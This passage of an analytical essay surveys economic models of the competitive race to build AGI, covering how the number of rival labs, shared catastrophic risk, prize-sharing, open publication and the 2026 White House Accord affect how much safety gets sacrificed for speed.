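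The good fit is weak evidence for these models. They can produce almost any small number of rivals, depending on the difficulty or number of prizes assumed, so a field of five or ten rules out very little.

The leading group was also small before the race began. The historical median of three models a year near the largest training run comes from data that start in 2010, when computing power was already concentrated in a few projects but few companies were spending serious money on AGI. A shortage of chips, capital or experienced researchers could keep the group small today even without a contest.

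Changes in the number of teams over time would be better evidence than a single count. Naudé and Dimitri said the field would stay small because AGI is hard, so a good test would be whether teams leave when the problem gets harder and the prize stays the same. Those conditions haven't occurred. Anthropic's rate of spending on computing rose about 90-fold between 2023 and late 2026, but the expected prize grew too, and in the models, the number of teams doesn't change if the two grow together.

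### Would a bust or a slowdown protect the leaders?

*Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, expects the AI industry to become less competitive because development costs and the preference for ever-larger models favor established companies. *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), in the *Minnesota Law Review*, responds to such concerns by arguing that the industry is highly innovative despite having few players. It warns that breaking up market power could raise prices and reduce quality in the long run, because companies invest in innovation partly in the hope of large profits.

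A financial crash could shrink the field quickly. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, compares AI to the railroads and warns that dominant firms could absorb their failing rivals unless regulators act first. The contest models support the part about rivals failing. Halving what investors think AGI is worth has the same effect on entry as doubling every team's costs. In the four-team lottery, either change drives out C and leaves A and B.

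The survivors needn't be today's leaders, though. A crash would be hardest on companies that depend on new investment, such as OpenAI, and easiest on those with profitable parents, such as Google DeepMind. It would also leave a lot of cheap chips. If the largest companies bought them all, the field would shrink further, but if anyone could rent them, new teams could enter for much less than they could now.

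*How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports a similar concern among critics, that deliberately slowing development at the largest companies could consolidate their power just as others are trying to catch up.

The OpenRouter evidence gives this concern some support, but only for a slowdown that applies to every developer. According to Zhang and colleagues, how quickly a model loses customers depends on how fast its rivals' models improve. If a freeze stopped all developers from improving their models, the leaders would keep most of their customers. If it stopped only the leaders, a Chinese laboratory six or seven months behind could catch up in about that time, and the number of serious rivals would rise. Even a universal freeze might not protect the leaders' profits for long, because developers whose models no longer improve would have to compete on price.

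## Does a smaller number of rivals make the race safer?

Naudé and Dimitri assume that fewer teams are safer, but their model can't test this because no team in it chooses how careful to be. In models where teams choose, adding a rival usually increases the danger. But two rivals are already dangerous in most of these models, and changing the prize or imposing a rule that binds every team can lower the risk more than removing a team does.

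### Giving up safety to win

The idea that fewer rivals make the race safer comes mainly from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report that became a journal article in 2016. In its model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

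Suppose one team has a capability of 1.2 and chooses a safety of 0.9, while another has a capability of 1.0 and chooses 0.5. The less capable team wins, by 0.5 to 0.3. The winner's safety is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so this race has a 50 percent chance of ending in disaster.

A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a safe AI, where e is the teams' enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, µ, determines how much a team can gain by taking risks. Dropping every precaution makes up for only a small difference in capability if µ is 10, but for any difference if µ is 0.5.

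The result depends on what the teams know. If no team knows any team's capability, even its own, they all choose the same level of safety. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01/µ, however many rivals it has. The cut hurts it only if it would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n when there are n teams. With more rivals, a team therefore expects to lose less by cutting safety, and the level that teams choose is µ/(e × n), capped at 1. With µ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2.

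If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of x/(e × n − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the biggest risks, but the most capable team still wins.

If everyone knows everything, the most capable team also wins, but it has to be careless enough to discourage the runner-up. Suppose it leads by 0.3 and enmity is 1. If it chose a safety of 0.5, the runner-up could win with a safety just under 0.2, and would prefer that small chance of success to certain defeat. The leader therefore cuts its safety to 0.3, where the runner-up could win only by giving up all precautions. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity.

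Their formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is 1:

| µ | Teams | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 4 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 4 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 1.3% | 10% |
| 10 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

Five teams are usually more dangerous than two. When all capabilities are known, the danger grows because the leader's margin tends to shrink as teams are added. With µ at 4, the average gap between the top two teams is 1.33 in a race of two and 0.67 in a race of five. The exception is a race in which skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in such a race, and a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too, which is less likely with five teams than with two. At this level of enmity, five teams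 are safer than two once µ exceeds about 7.3.

Information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous because a team that learns it is weak has little to lose by taking risks, and a leader that sees a close rival may lose if it is too cautious. Armstrong and colleagues found that the race is always safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. Whether it is riskier for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the parameters. With two teams and both µ and e at 0.5, the risk is 78 percent if teams know only their own capability and 67 percent if they know everyone's.

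When nobody's capability is known, halving enmity (e) reduces the risk exactly as much as halving the number of teams (n), because safety depends on e × n. The report therefore recommends building trust and agreeing on common aims as well as merging teams.

In this model, the only drawback of safety is that it can put a team behind its rivals, so a lone team would choose total safety. Naudé and Dimitri's main model leaves only one active team. Taken literally, the two models together imply that racing poses no danger and that there is no problem for the proposed taxes and procurement contracts to fix.

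### The same resources, split among more firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) drops the assumption that the only drawback of safety is falling behind in the race. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total money and researchers among more firms shifts some of them from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it does.

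They also find a critical market size below which a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI. Above it, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk reverses at the critical size. When there are few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer, because firms spend some of them on safety. Limits on computing power could therefore increase the risk in a small field. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting the ones that remain.

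### What the catastrophe percentages mean

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan quantifies the danger with a model of a takeoff period, which starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Devoting more gets the laboratory to the end of the period sooner and improves its chance of a commercial prize, but leaves less time to learn how to make powerful AI safe. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all the laboratories.

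| Laboratories | Computing spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule sets the same research share for every laboratory, at the level that is best for them jointly. Without the rule, each laboratory considers only the part of the danger it adds that falls on itself, and that part shrinks as the number of laboratories grows. A larger field also gives each laboratory more rivals to take the prize from. The risk is the same with four laboratories as with five because in both cases they reach the model's limit, which reserves the last 5 percent of computing for safety.

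These percentages aren't forecasts. The 75 percent risk and the 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that three laboratories would choose to spend 50 percent on research, and the figures for the other fields depend on that assumption. If the starting risk is 25 percent instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent. The method stops working if the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, because laboratories would then want to spend more than half their computing on research even with no prize for speed. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of catastrophe below that level, at 5 to 10 percent.

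The table also assumes that a fourth laboratory adds no danger of its own. At any given research share, the industry's total hazard is the same however many laboratories there are, so larger fields are riskier only because of their speed. If the hazard per laboratory is fixed instead, the pressure to race peaks at three laboratories and falls in larger fields, because each laboratory's expected prize gets smaller. Under Gan's formula, five laboratories would race as hard as two. But there would be two and a half times as many sources of danger, so if two laboratories had a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, five would have an 82 percent chance. Total risk rises with the number of laboratories in all the cases Gan calculated, from one to five.

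Fewer rivals therefore still make the race safer, but making the prize depend less on speed can reduce the risk more than removing one laboratory. With three laboratories, halving the contest's sensitivity to arrival dates lowers the risk to 49 percent, slightly below the risk with two in the original contest. If the prize didn't depend on speed at all, the risk with three would be 12 percent.

A single laboratory would have nobody to race, and the formula implies that it would choose the same pace as under the common rule. Shrinking the field therefore helps most at the last step, from two laboratories to one.

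### How two firms can race to disaster

With only two firms, cooperation ought to be fairly easy. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that each advance until they decide to stop for good. Advancing the frontier risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits, but the risk disappears once both have stopped. When the risk is high compared with the profit from advancing, each firm wants to stop if the other will. Both do stop if they can see each other stop and each knows that the other is rational.

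If news of a stop travels too slowly, neither firm may be willing to stop first. Racing forever is then one possible equilibrium, and it makes disaster certain. In the numerical example, with time measured in years, this equilibrium requires an average delay of more than 15 years. But the example assumes an extreme danger, a 63 percent chance of disaster in each year of racing, so the firms have a strong reason to stop.

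Distrust can keep firms racing even when news is faster. Suppose each firm thinks the other might never stop, and news takes two years on average to arrive. Racing to disaster is then the only equilibrium if each firm gives the other less than about a 9 percent chance of being rational, and it remains one possible equilibrium until that chance reaches about 17 percent. Lowering the yearly risk of disaster to 42 percent raises the 17 percent threshold to 44 percent, so firms need more trust when the danger is less obvious.

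Learning sooner that a rival has stopped can also make things worse. Suppose each firm gives the other an 8 percent chance of being rational. The two can agree to stop together if the news takes longer than about 2.3 years to arrive. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, they can't, because each would rather keep going until it sees that the other has stopped. Below seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, since a rational rival will follow quickly. Better monitoring could therefore do harm if it cuts the delay to less than 2.3 years but not to less than seven months. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, the dangerous information is about how capable the teams are.

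In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that can slow down, pause and restart while safety research advances at a steady rate. The firms race when the danger is low and keep to the pace of safety research when it is high. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome can sustain itself. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their best models for a while before releasing them, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

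Even firms that trust each other may accept a lot of danger. Suppose racing would raise both firms' profits by 20 percent a year, and safety research can support only half that growth. If the firms slowed down to match it, they would give up 10 percentage points of growth a year. By the paper's formula, both would prefer to race forever unless racing carried a hazard of at least 10 percent a year. A merger wouldn't solve this, because the owners would still count only their own losses.

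### When the size of the disaster doesn't matter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a worse possible disaster may not slow the race at all. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to whoever deploys it first, deployment costs 10, and there is a 60 percent chance that the system is safe. If it isn't, each of two players loses 300. A player that goes first can expect to lose 70:

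0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 300 − 10 = −70

If a player lets its rival go first, it gets no prize and still faces the disaster, so it can expect to lose 120. Going first is better by 50. If each player stood to lose 3,000 in the disaster, the expected loss would be 1,150 from going first and 1,200 from letting the rival go first, so going first would still be better by 50. The size of the disaster doesn't change this difference because the player faces the same expected loss from it either way.

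In this example, players race to deploy once AGI is worth more than about 17, even though going first brings an expected loss until AGI is worth about 217. A planner who counted both players' losses would wait until it was worth about 417. Tan calls the range in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and it gets wider as the disaster gets worse. With more players, the loss from a disaster still cancels out of each comparison between two of them, so having only a few rivals doesn't restore caution.

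A player that thinks it is more careful than its rival has an even stronger reason to hurry, and in that case a greater danger speeds up the race. If the player expects the rival's system to be safe only 50 percent of the time, going first is better by 80 when the disaster means a loss of 300 and by 350 when the loss is 3,000.

The argument depends on the rival deploying immediately if the player doesn't. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that doesn't strike can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes it more cautious. *Information Hazards in AI Races* mentions a similar argument about biological weapons, that countries have rarely used them partly because they are quite likely to infect the user. A shared disaster can deter people when holding back helps them avoid it. In AI, holding back helps only if the rival holds back too. Fudenberg and Koh's firms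 can achieve this if they trust each other enough and see each other stop soon enough.

Governments may be worse placed to do this than companies. Rendall and colleagues warn that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they thought falling behind a rival was unacceptable. Even a race between only two states could carry this risk.

### Sharing the prize

If racing is dangerous because the winner gets so much, one remedy is to give the loser a share. In Tan's model, each unit the winner hands over narrows the gap between winning and losing by two units, because the winner has one less and the loser has one more. In the example above, the loser would have to receive 48 percent of the prize for the players to wait as long as the planner would. If the disaster cost 3,000, the loser would have to receive almost half.

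Tan cites the windfall clause, a pledge to give away enormous profits, as a way to do this. But if the winner gave its profits to charity instead of to its rival, losing would be no more attractive than before, and the formula implies that the winner would have to give away 96 percent to get the same delay.

Tan's other remedy is liability. A company would deposit money before deploying AGI and lose it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. Tan calculates that the deposit must be twice each player's loss from the disaster, or 600 in the example, and concedes that nobody could post that much against a global catastrophe. But this calculation assumes that the company loses the deposit only if its AI turns out to be unsafe. If the company lost it for any uncertified deployment, as Tan's text describes, a deposit of 240 would be enough. Smaller deposits would also help, especially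 against survivable disasters.

Prize-sharing would probably attract more teams, as sharing did in the experiments at Purdue, but Gan's results suggest that the weaker incentive to hurry would affect safety more than the extra rivals would. Enforcement is the harder problem, as it was for a tax on the winner.

### Publishing every advance

In an ideal form of open source, every laboratory would publish its capability findings immediately, so all would work from the same frontier. Gan shows that they would then slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone imposing it. A laboratory that did more research couldn't get ahead, because it would move its rivals forward as much as itself. It would also bear the full danger of its extra research relative to what it gained, because the danger and the earlier arrival would both come from the shared frontier.

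*Racing to the Precipice* seems to imply the opposite. If publication made all the teams equally capable and they knew it, the leader's margin and its safety would both be zero. The results differ because Armstrong and colleagues let a team win by cutting corners even when its rivals are just as capable, while in Gan's ideal version nobody can win by moving faster. Publication therefore helps only if it leaves laboratories no private way to pull ahead, such as skipping tests before a release.

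Gan acknowledges that publication would fall short in practice. A delay of a few months would give the publishing laboratory a head start, and any research it kept private would bring back a reason to race. The model also doesn't account for foreign rivals reading the findings. And because the catastrophe it covers is a loss of control, it leaves out the danger that someone might deliberately misuse the published research.

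### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and misalignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent auditor, and have a board committee oversee the results. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord contains no penalties, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary.

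Gan argues that the Accord won't slow the race because it sets no limit on speed, and each company gains as much from hurrying as before. The Accord could still reduce the risk by making companies do more safety work. If three companies each raised the share of their computing used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the risk would fall from 75 to about 54 percent, even though they would also do more capability research. Removing one of the three would reduce the risk by about as much. But the Accord doesn't require this increase, and the same share under a common rule would lower the risk to 4 percent.

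A voluntary promise to go slowly would do less than a binding rule. If only one of the three laboratories in Gan's model adopted the common rule's pace, the others would cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk would be 57 percent. The University of Chicago reports a more hopeful finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that rivals should slow down when one company credibly commits to caution. Rivals slow down in both results in this case, but Gan's calculation suggests that the response would be too small to replace a rule.

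The Accord might affect speed through disclosure, which Gan's model doesn't include. In Fudenberg and Koh's work, hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, so auditors could help companies slow down together by revealing how advanced each company's unreleased models are. But the Accord doesn't require companies to publish the audits, and slow or partial disclosure might not help.

### Who would hold the power

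In these models, the case for safety is strongest when only one team is in the race, but that gives one organization control of a technology that might dominate the world. The models mostly leave this out. A safe AGI counts as a success whoever owns it, and enmity measures only how much the teams dislike losing to each other.

A rough calculation shows how much the omission could matter. Suppose a lone laboratory has a 6 percent risk of catastrophe and three racing laboratories have a 75 percent risk. If we count an abuse of power as equal in harm to a catastrophe, and assume that only the lone laboratory could commit one, the monopoly is better if the chance of abuse is below about 73 percent. With Gan's lower risks of 3.8 and 25 percent, that threshold drops to 22 percent. Someone who thinks the race is only slightly dangerous should therefore be very reluctant to accept a monopoly for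 safety.

That calculation makes the race look better than it is, because a winner-takes-all contest ends with one winner even if fifty teams enter. Many competitors protect against concentrated power only if several of them still have significant power after the race. Competition during the race may help by keeping any one company from gaining too much political influence or too large a lead. Sharing the prize helps more directly and also weakens the reason to race.

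A common rule could let several laboratories survive while removing most of the danger, but it might protect them from newcomers. Fudenberg and Koh note that after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in September 2026, other leaders of American AI firms soon supported the idea, but critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. Both sides could be right. Bueno de Mesquita points out that companies may want regulation because it relieves them of the pressure to sacrifice safety, so a proposed rule isn't bad just because it serves their interests.

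Competition law raises a similar difficulty, since an agreement among rivals to slow down can look like a cartel. Gan suggests treating standards for research speed differently from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless. Even the Accord, which has no provisions on speed, may raise antitrust concerns because its signatories plan to meet regularly to set safety standards.

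Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can improve welfare in some circumstances, but so can adding a cautious public competitor. A government project that put safety before speed could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private companies to be more careful. The extra competitor would then make the race less dangerous, provided the government stayed cautious when a rival pulled ahead.
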